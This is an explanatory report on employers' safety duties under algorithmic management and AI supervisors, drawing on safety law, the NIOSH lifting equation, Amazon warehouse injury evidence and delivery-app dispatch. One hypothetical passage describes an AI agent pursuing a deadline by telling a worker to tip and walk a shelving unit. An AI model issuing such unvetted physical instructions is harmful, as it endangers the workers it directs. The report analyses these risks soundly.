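# Employer safety duties when AI agents direct or supervise human workers

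## What is an employer's safety duty, and what changes when software gives the orders?

Employers in most industrial countries have a safety duty, a legal obligation to protect their workers from risks to health and safety. The duty covers machines and chemicals, but also how the employer organises work, including how fast people must go, who does which task and how closely they are watched. Software now does much of this organising. Algorithmic management is the usual term for using software to assign, pace, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers, with or without artificial intelligence. A newer kind of software is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, scheduling software and cameras. An AI supervisor is an AI agent that gives instructions to human workers or decides their tasks, hours or pace.

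Suppose a warehouse foreman tells a worker to pick the next forty items in ten minutes, or one every fifteen seconds. The foreman works for the employer, so the employer is responsible for the pace, much as it would be for an unguarded saw. The foreman is also on the same floor, and may notice that six of the items are heavy sacks on a low shelf, or that the picker is limping, and allow fifteen minutes instead. If the same instruction appears on a handheld scanner with a countdown clock, the employer owes the same duty. But perhaps nobody chose the items or is watching the picker, and the countdown includes no extra time for the sacks.

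Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its statement on AI that the law it enforces applies whatever technology an employer uses, because most of that law goes back to a 1974 act that sets objectives without prescribing how to reach them. In the same statement, HSE says employers must carry out a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. It plans to work on new guidance on how the law applies to AI in 2026/27.

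### Hazards, risks and the order of controls

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a heavy sack, a wet floor or a relentless pace of work. Risk combines the chance that the hazard will harm someone with how bad the harm would be. A heavy sack that nobody lifts poses almost no risk, but the risk is considerable if workers have to lift it from a low shelf in a busy aisle, with fifteen seconds allowed for each pick.

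In a risk assessment, the employer identifies the hazards, the people they could harm and the measures needed. For the forty items, a serious assessment would cover the weights, the shelf heights, the walking distance and how many hours a picker keeps up the rate. It would also cover whether any pickers are new, pregnant or recovering from an injury. The employer should repeat the assessment when the work changes.

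Safety practice ranks safety measures, called controls, by how little they depend on people behaving perfectly. The best control removes the hazard, for example by ending the lifting of sacks by hand or dropping the ten-minute limit. Next come engineering controls, such as a lift table or shelves at waist height. Instruction and training rank well below these, because a trained worker who is tired or hurried will still bend the wrong way. If the required rate leaves no time to lift with the legs, a scanner message telling workers to do so is therefore among the weakest controls an employer can use. Fuller versions of the ranking add substitution of something less dangerous after removal, and put protective equipment last.

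Removing a physical hazard often means buying equipment or rebuilding part of the site. When software sets a hazardous pace of work, whoever controls the settings can lower it in an afternoon, though the employer loses output. In Britain and Australia, the safety duty is limited to what is "reasonably practicable", which weighs a risk against the cost and difficulty of reducing it. An employer that controls the settings will struggle to argue that slowing the pace is too difficult, so any dispute will mostly be about the cost of lost output.

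### Specific standards, general duties and the regulators

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, writes and enforces federal safety standards, though some states, including California, run their own programmes. HSE and local authorities enforce the law in Great Britain. In the European Union, national labour inspectorates enforce the law, while the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) gathers evidence and gives advice. SafeWork NSW is the regulator in New South Wales.

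These bodies use two kinds of rule. A specific standard tells the employer what to do about a known hazard, such as how high a guardrail must be. A general duty states the required result and lets the employer choose how to achieve it. In American law, both appear in one section of the United States Code, *Duties of employers and employees* (2021). Employers must comply with OSHA's standards and, under the General Duty Clause, provide work free from "recognized hazards" that cause, or probably will cause, death or serious physical harm. The University of Utah's *General Duty Clause* explains that OSHA has used the clause against serious hazards that its detailed standards do not cover. No federal standard caps the speed of warehouse picking, so a federal case about the forty items would have to rely on the clause, and OSHA would have to prove several elements.

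The general duties also differ in whom they protect. Under the American clause, an employer has obligations only to its own employees, according to an article in the National Law Review. British law instead places the duty on the person or organisation that creates the risk, as HSE describes it. The two approaches give the same result for a warehouse that manages its own staff, but they can differ when one company's software sets the pace for another company's workers or for self-employed couriers.

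### Three degrees of automation

In the mildest arrangement, software advises a manager, who makes the decision. For example, a program might forecast the afternoon's orders and propose a rota, or flag a slow picker. EU-OSHA's *Towards AI-based and algorithmic worker management systems* calls such systems semi-automated and reserves "automated" for systems that make decisions without human supervision. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a European Commission survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies used AI or algorithmic management, and described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. The companies reported this figure themselves, and it presumably leaves out decisions where a manager approves the software's proposal within seconds.

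Software can also set tasks and pace itself, by fixed rules or by optimisation. A fixed rule might allow fifteen seconds for every item. An optimiser searches for the assignment of items to pickers that takes the least total time within the constraints its designers set. At 240 picks an hour and five kilograms an item, one person moves 1.2 tonnes an hour, and a program that counts only seconds doesn't account for that weight. But the employer knows before the first shift that every order will specify an item, a place and a time, so it can work out the worst case and cap the rate and the load.

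Systems that learn from data make this harder, since they may raise a target after the risk assessment is done. It is difficult to say how many do. Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, reviewed 138 papers for EU-OSHA and complained that scholars often fail to separate AI from simple rule-based algorithms. In some published cases, readers cannot tell whether the employer used any AI at all. The distinction matters to the person writing the risk assessment, even though a given target puts the same strain on a picker's back either way.

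An AI agent that converses with workers can also give them open-ended instructions that nobody wrote in advance. Suppose an employer gives an agent the goal of clearing a stockroom by Friday. The agent might message a worker to move a shelving unit and, when the worker replies that the trolley is missing, suggest tipping the unit and walking it across the floor on its corners. No designer chose that method, and no safety officer reviewed it. A picking program specifies what to fetch and how fast, but leaves the lifting technique to the worker or a vetted training course. The agent can also specify the technique on the spot, even though its only information about the room may come from a camera or a floor plan.

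The same flexibility could make work safer. A worker can tell an agent about a wet aisle or a sore shoulder, and the agent can change the order, which a countdown clock cannot do. Whether or not it does, the employer cannot check every possible order beforehand, so the assessment has to cover the limits on the agent, such as which kinds of physical task it may order and when it must hand over to a person.

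### From pace to injury

Musculoskeletal disorders and psychosocial risks come up constantly in this field. A musculoskeletal disorder is an injury to muscles, tendons, joints or nerves, often caused by repeated or forceful movement. A psychosocial risk is a risk to health from how work is organised, such as overload, lack of control or constant monitoring. EU-OSHA describes how the second can lead to the first. An employer brings in a system that directs people to work faster and tracks their performance, the workers feel the pressure and skip breaks they need, and the resulting stress and exhaustion lead to accidents and musculoskeletal disorders.

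Control over the work matters because it gives workers what the review by Reinhold and colleagues, borrowing from ergonomics, calls "margin of manoeuvre", the room to develop different ways of meeting a production target without damaging their health. A warehouse picker with some margin can take the heavy items first, while fresh, or slow down for ten minutes and catch up later. Software that fixes the sequence and times each step removes that room, even if the daily total stays the same. Warehouses are the standard example, but the review also cites the British bank Barclays, which used software in some offices to track time at desks and the length of toilet breaks, and told workers when a break was too long.

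According to EU-OSHA, supervisors do a lot to ease the strain of jobs that combine high demands with little autonomy, and workers who lose that contact when software replaces a supervisor may suffer more stress.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, gives this some support. In the 2024 worker survey it uses, employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands and more job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed the resources a job provides. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for automated task allocation. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more exhaustion among people whose jobs were already strained. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether the software or the strain came first, and employers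 may well install monitoring software in jobs that were already hard.

For physical injuries the common yardstick is the recordable injury rate, the number of recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers a year:

rate = recorded cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with 27 recorded cases and 900,000 hours worked has a rate of 27 × 200,000 ÷ 900,000, or 6.0. Dividing by hours allows a fair comparison between a large site and a small one, or between a year with much overtime and a year with little. But the rate counts a sprained wrist the same as a crushed hand, and it leaves out most psychosocial harm.

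### How common algorithmic management is

The best-known international figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey asked about 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to tracking fatigue. The polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at workplaces of 20 or more people between June and August 2024, according to Stan's *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (2026). The first four rows below come from an OECD policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, and the last row comes from Stan's article.

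| Share of managers whose firm has software to... | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do any of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The OECD's rates in the top row are high because its definition is broad, according to its brief. It counts the collection of worker data even when no program processes the data. Narrower questions produce much lower numbers. Eurofound found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the hours of 10%. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one estimate that 14.5% of EU firms use algorithmic management, and another that it affects 42.3% of workers. The 42.3% figure comes from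 the same 2024 survey that Eurofound used. Eurofound's three groups could add up to that figure only if they hardly overlapped, so it presumably rests on a wider definition.

The bottom row matters most for safety because workers have to keep up with a rate on a screen if they can be punished for missing it. Lawyers call a required amount or speed of work a quota when missing it can lead to discipline. For sanctions, the OECD brief gives only an average across the six countries, 14%, which matches the average of the figures in Stan's article. Stan also reports that 72% of American firms track the speed of work with software, compared with 15% in the European countries.

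Stan's headline attributes the transatlantic gap to the law. The OECD brief is more cautious about why firms avoid the more consequential tools, and lists regulation alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between them. The American answers are unusually uniform. More than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools and very few reported fewer than eight, so firms seem to have either nearly all of the tools or none. Perhaps American employers buy the functions in one package, or some managers said yes to every item. A gap of 67% to 4% is large enough that a good deal of such error would not eliminate it, but the exact ratio is less reliable than the direction.

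Among managers whose firms use the software, 27% told the OECD that protection of workers' physical and mental health was inadequate, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the software, most often a set of guidelines. HSE expects a risk assessment from any British employer whose AI affects health and safety, and guidelines do not amount to one.

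## Does software-set pace injure warehouse workers?

Nearly all the detailed evidence is about Amazon, which employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024, according to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US trade unions. The fullest account of how Amazon sets pace is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders after an 18-month investigation. The staff interviewed 135 workers who had answered a call for evidence, and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. Neither the workers nor the documents are a representative sample. Amazon disputes the main conclusions, and some of its objections are good.

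### How the system sets and enforces a pace

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, a picker stands at a workstation while robots bring tall containers of goods. The picker finds the item shown on the screen, scans it and puts it in a bin. The software can use the scan times to calculate how many items the picker handles per hour, which Amazon calls the rate, and the average number of seconds between scans, which Amazon calls takt time.

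Amazon compares these figures with expected ones. Pickers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers expected 350 to 450 items an hour. The expected rates ranged from 220 to 350 for stowing goods and reached 600 for a machine that seals small packets. Some workstations show a timer that restarts at every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less per scan over the whole shift, including any time spent stretching, going to the toilet or waiting for a broken machine. A packer near St Louis had a card that listed a limit of 37 seconds to box an order, whether it contained one item or thirty.

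Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. But a pace that most people can manage this week may still injure some of them after a year. A standard based on colleagues' output can also rise over time, because someone is always slowest and workers may speed up to avoid being that person.

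The strength of this effect depends on the penalties. Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that it compares workers doing the same job at the same site each week, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline once they have worked 160 hours. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is very rare. In 2020, a worker also had to be at or below half the expected rate to receive a warning, which would protect most people who were only a little slow. The Committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. Managers also have to seek out the slowest workers during the shift, and audit software prompts them to ask for the worker's current rate and the day's goal.

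Amazon tracks inactivity separately, and its best-known measure is "time off task", which it once counted from any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans. Filings from a labour dispute at its Staten Island warehouse show that the total included toilet visits, conversations and getting lost, according to Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*. Managers had to question the worker with the most time off task. Thirty minutes in a day could bring a written warning and 120 minutes could bring dismissal, according to Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* (2022). Amazon has since loosened the measure. It announced in June 2021 that it would average the time over a longer period before approaching anyone, according to Claims Journal, and by 2024 it was telling the Senate that time off task begins only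 after an hour of unexplained inactivity in a shift.

The most quoted evidence on dismissal is a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent in September 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints about labour rights, after a dismissed worker complained to the board. The lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site for missing productivity and quality targets. CBS News, citing documents obtained by The Verge, put the number at about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore in just over a year. According to the documents, as quoted by Conservative Daily News (2019), Amazon's system issued warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors".

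Amazon told The Verge that supervisors can always override the system. It also disowned the letter, saying its outside lawyer had been wrong about automatic firing, as KUOW, a Seattle radio station, reported in *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Amazon had reason to stress that no manager singled anyone out when it was answering a dismissed worker's complaint, and to stress the role of managers when it faced headlines about robot bosses.

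In December 2023, software recorded 48 minutes of unexplained inactivity in one morning for an Amazon worker in Washington State, who said it came from several trips to the toilet. A manager reviewed the figure, excused 14 minutes, mostly for the walk there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34, according to records that Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee. Even a generous override has limited value for safety, because it comes after the worker has already spent the shift hurrying to avoid a warning.

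Scan data also gives an incomplete record of the work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research with Amazon warehouse workers, including observation of their online communities and 16 interviews. It found discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour people put in, and someone had to resolve them by hand. Workers also used what they called "tricks" to resist the tracking. The paper compares these with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers enjoyed making a contest of beating their quotas and produced more for the company. The study suggests that an employer who relies on scan data alone for a risk assessment could misjudge how hard people are working. It did not measure injuries, and 16 interviews cannot show how common the tricks are.

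Amazon also installs games with leaderboards on workstations, and players advance by working faster. It says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed anyone up. But a low-level manager showed the Senate investigators a screen in Amazon's audit software attributing a 20% rise in productivity to the games, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account.

### From a faster rate to an injured back

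The risk of a musculoskeletal disorder depends on how much force a movement takes, how often the worker repeats it, the worker's posture, and how much time the body has to recover. Each lift compresses the discs of the lower back and strains the muscles and tendons around them. A higher rate adds lifts and shortens the rest between them. It can also worsen posture, because a person in a hurry twists instead of stepping around, or reaches up instead of fetching a ladder. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they skipped ladders and didn't ask for help with heavy items because doing either would have made them miss their rate.

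The best-known way to put numbers on this is the revised lifting equation of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety. It gives a recommended weight that nearly all healthy workers could lift over a shift of up to eight hours without a raised risk of lower back pain:

recommended weight = 23 kg × H × V × D × A × F × C

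The 23 kg applies to an occasional lift in ideal conditions. Each letter is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that reduces it. H falls as the hands move away from the body, V falls as the lift's starting point moves above or below about knuckle height, and D falls as the load travels further up or down. A accounts for twisting, C for grip quality, and F for lifts per minute and hours spent lifting.

Suppose a worker lifts 10 kg cartons with good handles, close to the body, at knuckle height and without twisting. Every multiplier except F is then 1. The values of F below come from NIOSH's applications manual and apply to lifting that lasts between two and eight hours. The last column gives NIOSH's lifting index, which is the carton's weight divided by the recommended weight. NIOSH treats an index above 1 as a raised risk for some workers.

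| Lifts per minute | Seconds per lift | F | Recommended weight | Lifting index for 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.65 | 15.0 kg | 0.67 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.45 | 10.4 kg | 0.97 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.18 | 4.1 kg | 2.4 |

At four lifts a minute, which is the foreman's pace of forty items in ten minutes, the carton is just within the weight NIOSH recommends. At eight lifts a minute it is more than twice the recommended weight, although neither the carton nor the posture has changed. If the worker holds the carton 40 cm in front of the spine instead of 25 cm, H drops to 0.625 and the recommended weights fall to 9.3 kg at two lifts a minute, 6.5 kg at four and 2.6 kg at eight, so the carton is too heavy even at the slowest pace.

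The table also shows that lifting faster doesn't always move more weight within the limit. At the recommended weight, this worker moves 30 kg a minute with two lifts and 41 kg with four, but only 33 kg with eight, because the recommended weight per lift has fallen so far. An optimiser constrained by the equation would therefore not move more weight by raising this worker's pace from four lifts a minute to eight.

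NIOSH designed its lifting equation for two-handed lifting, so it does not apply to a picker who grabs a phone case with one hand. It also covers shifts of only up to eight hours, and Amazon's usually last ten. Its multipliers are based largely on laboratory studies of strength and fatigue, so a lifting index of 2.4 does not mean 2.4 times as many injuries.

### What the injury records show

American employers have to report injuries to OSHA site by site, so anyone can compare Amazon with the rest of the industry. Using these reports, the Strategic Organizing Center found that Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.2 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 3.7 at all other warehouses. Amazon's rate was 66% higher, based on unrounded rates. For what the Center calls serious injuries, the rates were 5.9 and 3.0.

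"Serious" here means any injury that puts a worker on light duty or keeps them off work. In the Center's own figures, Amazon's rate of injuries with time off work was 1.0 per 100, lower than at other warehouses. Its excess was entirely in light-duty cases, at 4.9 per 100. Across all of Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites, cases with time off fell from 2.6 per 100 in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024, while light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Amazon advertises a 75% fall in lost-time injuries between 2019 and 2023. Some of that fall may come from moving injured workers to lighter tasks instead of sending them home, which may well be better for them but doesn't prevent the injury.

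The two sides also disagree over the benchmark. Amazon compares its warehouses with the official average for sites with more than 1,000 workers, saying that its buildings in that comparison average 1,400. In 2023 that average was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, against 4.8 for warehouses of all sizes and about 6.5 at Amazon. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people in warehouses that large, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own warehouses. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, excluded Amazon and found 3.8 injuries per 100 workers at other companies' large warehouses, as The Nation (2024) reported, so size doesn't explain the gap. Amazon answered that competitors report injuries under different industry codes, which could distort the comparison, though competitors would have to report many injuries under other codes to close a gap of 71%. In parcel delivery, Amazon's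 rate of 6.3 in 2023 was well below the industry's 9.7.

The records may also be incomplete. The Senate investigators allege that Amazon's first-aid centres delay referrals to outside doctors, which can keep injuries out of the records. Amazon denies this and says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. If the investigators are right, the true gap between Amazon and other employers could be wider than the recorded one, unless other employers leave out just as many injuries.

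Amazon reports that its recordable rate in US warehousing fell 16% in 2025 and 39% over six years, while its lost-time rate was flat over the year. Reducing the Center's figure of 6.2 by 16% gives about 5.2, which is still around 40% above the 2024 rate at other warehouses.

In its reply to the Senate, Amazon argued that this trend refutes a trade-off between speed and safety, because it now delivers faster and injures fewer people. But Amazon attributes the faster delivery to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting steps out of the supply chain. If so, parcels can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster, and the trend is weak evidence of how picking faster affects workers.

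These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pace, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, shift lengths, staff turnover and mix of goods, any of which could account for part of the gap. Comparing Amazon with itself at different times of year removes some of these differences. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of the Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. But more people work longer hours during sales, which would raise these counts even if the pace stayed the same. Internal Amazon documents seen by the Senate investigators reportedly show that injury rates also peak in these weeks, which is better evidence that the work itself becomes more dangerous. However, sales also bring new recruits, long hours and understaffing, so the higher rates don't isolate the effect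 of pace either.

### What Amazon's own analysts found

Amazon has far better data on this question than any outsider. It can match each worker's scans, shifts, warnings and injuries, and several of its teams have done so. The Senate HELP Committee learned of two of these projects from testimony in Washington State's case over Amazon's pace of work, and then obtained some of the documents.

The first, Project Soteria, began with an unexpected fall in the total injury rate in Amazon's warehouses, to about 40% below its 2019 level, in the early months of the pandemic in 2020. Amazon had stopped monitoring individual work rates in early March, paused discipline for slow work soon after, and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The Soteria team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees, using 42 variables. Injuries were most strongly associated with the volume of orders, the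 number of items a person handled per hour and the total weight lifted. The team also concluded that the pause in discipline had helped reduce injuries, and that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered an average full-time worker's likelihood of reporting an injury by 15%.

The team called its analysis causal, but the pandemic is a poor natural experiment because it changed what people bought, who came to work, how close together they stood and perhaps how willing they were to visit a first-aid room. The effect of the pause in warnings for speed is also hard to isolate, because managers wrote more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety while it lasted.

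Soteria's finding about warnings is even harder to interpret. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. A review by European safety institutes gives that explanation some support. In *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 publications from 2022 to 2024 and found much the same path that EU-OSHA describes, from time pressure and lost control to stress, fatigue and accidents. However, they were studying psychosocial effects and did not estimate how many injuries a given pace causes. A simpler explanation at Amazon is that a worker whose back already hurts slows down, gets a warning for it, and later reports the injury.

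Soteria's team asked to keep the pause in discipline for slow work and to test more time off. Senior managers refused both and asked for recommendations that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". When Amazon restored discipline in October 2020, it lowered the threshold from the slowest 5% to the slowest 3%, as the team had proposed. It later went back to 5%. In 2022 the team recommended leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic container reached a worker. Amazon then asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis.

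Core AI came to the opposite conclusion, finding that people who worked faster had fewer injuries. Those averaging 250 items an hour were injured at nearly half the rate of those averaging 100. The team suggested that some workers had less skill and more "frailty", meaning an inherent likelihood of injury. Amazon relies on this work when it calls Soteria unsound, and notes that the Washington judge, who heard evidence about Soteria, did not find Amazon's pace hazardous.

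Core AI's result may well be correct, but it is little help in setting safe targets because it compares different people, while a target changes the pace of the same person. Experienced pickers are probably both faster and safer than beginners, so fast workers could have fewer injuries even if speeding up raises everyone's risk of injury. Injured workers also slow down. One man in Pennsylvania told the Senate investigators that he had managed 212 picks an hour before hurting his shoulder and could now do 55. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether working slowly had led to injuries or resulted from them. A safety regulator would also want to know whether workers with high targets rush and are hurt more often. Core AI allowed that they might, but it had no data on expected rates.

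Amazon followed Core AI's advice and dropped the pilot of slower robots. This was unfortunate, because a trial that slowed the containers at some randomly chosen stations but not at others would have come close to settling whether software-set pace injures workers.

A third team, in business intelligence, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses that handle small items, but weak correlations or none at several other kinds of site. The team did not account for how long people had worked there. Robots might explain the difference. They spare pickers the walk between shelves, but that walk also gave pickers a rest from lifting and reaching, and containers that arrive back to back leave few pauses. Amazon says other robots, which lift parcels and move heavy carts, reduce strain. The two kinds of robots could have opposite effects.

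Around 2021, the last project, Elderwand, estimated the cumulative compression on pickers' lower backs to find a safe number of picks. It arrived at an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker in the robotic warehouses was handling 2,398 items a shift, and at some sites the figure could exceed 3,000.

According to the Senate HELP Committee, Elderwand estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That estimate is questionable because going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction, so it seems to assume that risk falls in exact proportion to picks. Elderwand also estimated that each extra 100 items per shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would mean that removing 458 picks lowers the risk by only 3% to 4%. The smaller reduction would still matter across a workforce of hundreds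 of thousands, but it suggests that the number of picks is one cause among several.

The Elderwand proposal was to enforce the limit with software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast and require a break. Amazon ran a preliminary trial and now describes the intervention as ineffective. The trial was too small to detect any effect on injuries, a limitation acknowledged in advance in the project's own document, and an Amazon witness later testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. The trial therefore did not show whether fewer picks would reduce back injuries.

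### Software that lowers the load

The software that assigns a picker's next task can also make the work easier on the body. Amazon says its algorithms now steer items to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, where lifting and reaching put less strain on the back. It reports average reductions of 5% in the cumulative forces on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. These reductions are modest and are in force rather than injuries, but they require no effort or attention from the worker.

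In a job rotation pilot at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different task, according to documents obtained by the Senate HELP Committee. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%. The average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. Chance could explain a good part of the fall in disorders, because a site with 1,000 workers and six recordable injuries per 100 workers a year would record only about 15 in three months, and pickers would account for just some of those.

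Rotation also has to move the load to a different part of the body. Amazon has since introduced some rotation, but workers at several sites told the Committee that it was inconsistent or moved them between the jobs with the highest rates of musculoskeletal disorders. Software is well suited to avoiding this because it already records how many items each person has lifted that day and from which shelves.

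Short breaks have a mixed record. Since 2021 Amazon's workstations have offered a 30-second pause each hour for stretching or breathing exercises. According to an internal document, the pauses did not reduce recordable musculoskeletal disorders, which is not surprising because they take up less than 1% of the shift. In 2023 Amazon tried a slightly longer break for workers in their first six months, holding a mid-shift meeting with a safety video every two weeks instead of every four, and concluded that musculoskeletal disorders fell. Workers told the Committee that nobody could lift the way the videos show and still meet their required rate. But the meeting does stop work for a while, and a member of the Core AI team described it as a form of paid break, so perhaps the rest helped more than the video.

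## How do delivery apps affect the safety of couriers and drivers?

Food couriers work on public roads, usually on their own bicycles, scooters or motorcycles, so a delivery company can't redesign their workplace as a warehouse employer can. The company controls little besides the app, but the app's dispatch system assigns orders to couriers and sets their deadlines and pay. Those deadlines and pay rates can push couriers to take risks, such as running red lights, without the company telling them to. Many couriers are self-employed, and companies dispute whether they owe them any safety duty.

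### How a dispatch system creates time pressure

The delivery time quoted in an app combines estimates of how long the kitchen will need, how long the software will take to find a courier and how long the courier will travel. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) simulates a platform that works this way. In the simulation, finding a courier takes longest just after a surge in demand, because a queue of unassigned orders has built up, and this also delays later orders. Travel comes last, so a courier assigned an order that is already late can make up the lost minutes only by moving faster.

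When software estimates travel times from past trips, the estimates can also shrink without anyone deciding to shorten them. Suppose ten couriers regularly ride the same four kilometres. Six stop at every red light and take 20 minutes, while four run the lights and take 15. If the software uses the average, the next courier gets 18 minutes. The careful couriers are now two minutes late on every trip, and if lateness costs them money, some of them will start running lights too.

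| | Couriers taking 20 minutes | Couriers taking 15 minutes | Next allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 6 | 4 | 18 minutes |
| Second month | 3 | 7 | 16.5 minutes |
| Third month | 0 | 10 | 15 minutes |

The trip records show that the trip took 15 minutes, but not whether the courier ran red lights. Excluding trips above the speed limit wouldn't help much either, because four kilometres in 15 minutes averages only 16 km/h.

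Couriers can deliver quickly without riding recklessly. Mao, Ming and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform*, identified experience and knowledge of the area as factors that can affect delivery performance. A delivery time allowance based on data from couriers who know the area well would be too short for a newcomer who rides just as lawfully. *Workers’ Health under Algorithmic Management*, a research review, cites interviews in which newer couriers felt more pressure to deliver quickly than long-standing ones, who had learned to pace themselves.

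Batching, or giving one courier several orders to deliver in a single trip, can also put the courier behind schedule when one restaurant is slow. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) reports Chinese riders' accounts of an app that allowed more time when they carried more orders. Riders could report a slow restaurant up to twice and gain six minutes each time. But the extension applied only to that restaurant's order, so a rider who waited twelve minutes there got no extra time for the other deliveries.

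*Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) proposes reducing speeding with a dispatch method that minimises the time riders spend waiting for orders while keeping the customer's wait acceptable. The paper presents a mathematical model, not a field trial, but Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, has tried something similar. It gave some restaurants a free device to signal when food was ready and changed its dispatch rules. Waiting time per order at those restaurants fell 18% in a year, according to company figures reported by 云飞 (2026) in *美团推进算法治理优化* for the Chinese site iFeng.

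The pressure on couriers extends beyond a single order because their scores can affect later work. On some platforms, couriers with low customer ratings get fewer orders and worse shifts, according to *Worker participation and representation*, a report for EU-OSHA (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024). A courier who rides slowly today may earn less next week. A low acceptance rate can have the same effect, so a courier who declines a long trip in heavy rain may get fewer offers afterwards. Bonuses for volume encourage couriers to make one more delivery, often at the end of a long day. Demand also rises in bad weather, and some platforms pay extra then, so pay can be highest when the roads are most dangerous. Platforms would answer that the extra pay brings out more couriers and compensates them for the conditions, but it also gives tired couriers a reason to keep working.

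Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people involved in the industry in India for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*. Workers described penalties for traffic delays they couldn't control. Other interviewees said that targets in warehouses and dark stores (small local depots) weren't adjusted for heat or flooding.

Delivery companies can use dispatch software with human supervision and added safeguards for riders. Molina and colleagues describe two small Spanish cooperatives, owned by their riders, that do this. The researchers did not compare injuries among the cooperatives' riders with those at large platforms.

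### What studies of courier injuries show

*Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a review of public health research, summarises a study of 18 Chinese cities in which the arrival of food-delivery platforms was associated with an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city per year. The study counted incidents across each city, so it did not rely on couriers' memories. But platforms may have launched first in cities where traffic was already growing, and even if they caused the increase, they could have done so by putting more scooters on the road rather than by setting tight deadlines.

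Most other studies rely on couriers' own reports of whether they have crashed. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a systematic review, pooled such surveys and estimated that 25% of couriers had crashed, though the results varied so much between studies that the average means little. In Thailand, *A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders* found that 45.1% of the riders surveyed had been in a traffic accident. It also cites figures of 38% in Italy and 54% in Vietnam.

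These percentages don't account for how long each courier has worked, so they are not injury rates. If 45 of 100 riders have crashed after six months on the job, the work is far more dangerous than if the same number had crashed after five years. Calculating a rate requires hours or kilometres ridden, just as the recordable injury rate uses hours worked, and the platforms hold most of those data. Surveys of current couriers also miss people who were hurt badly enough to quit. People who are comfortable with risk may also be more likely to take the job, so some of them would have crashed often under any dispatch system.

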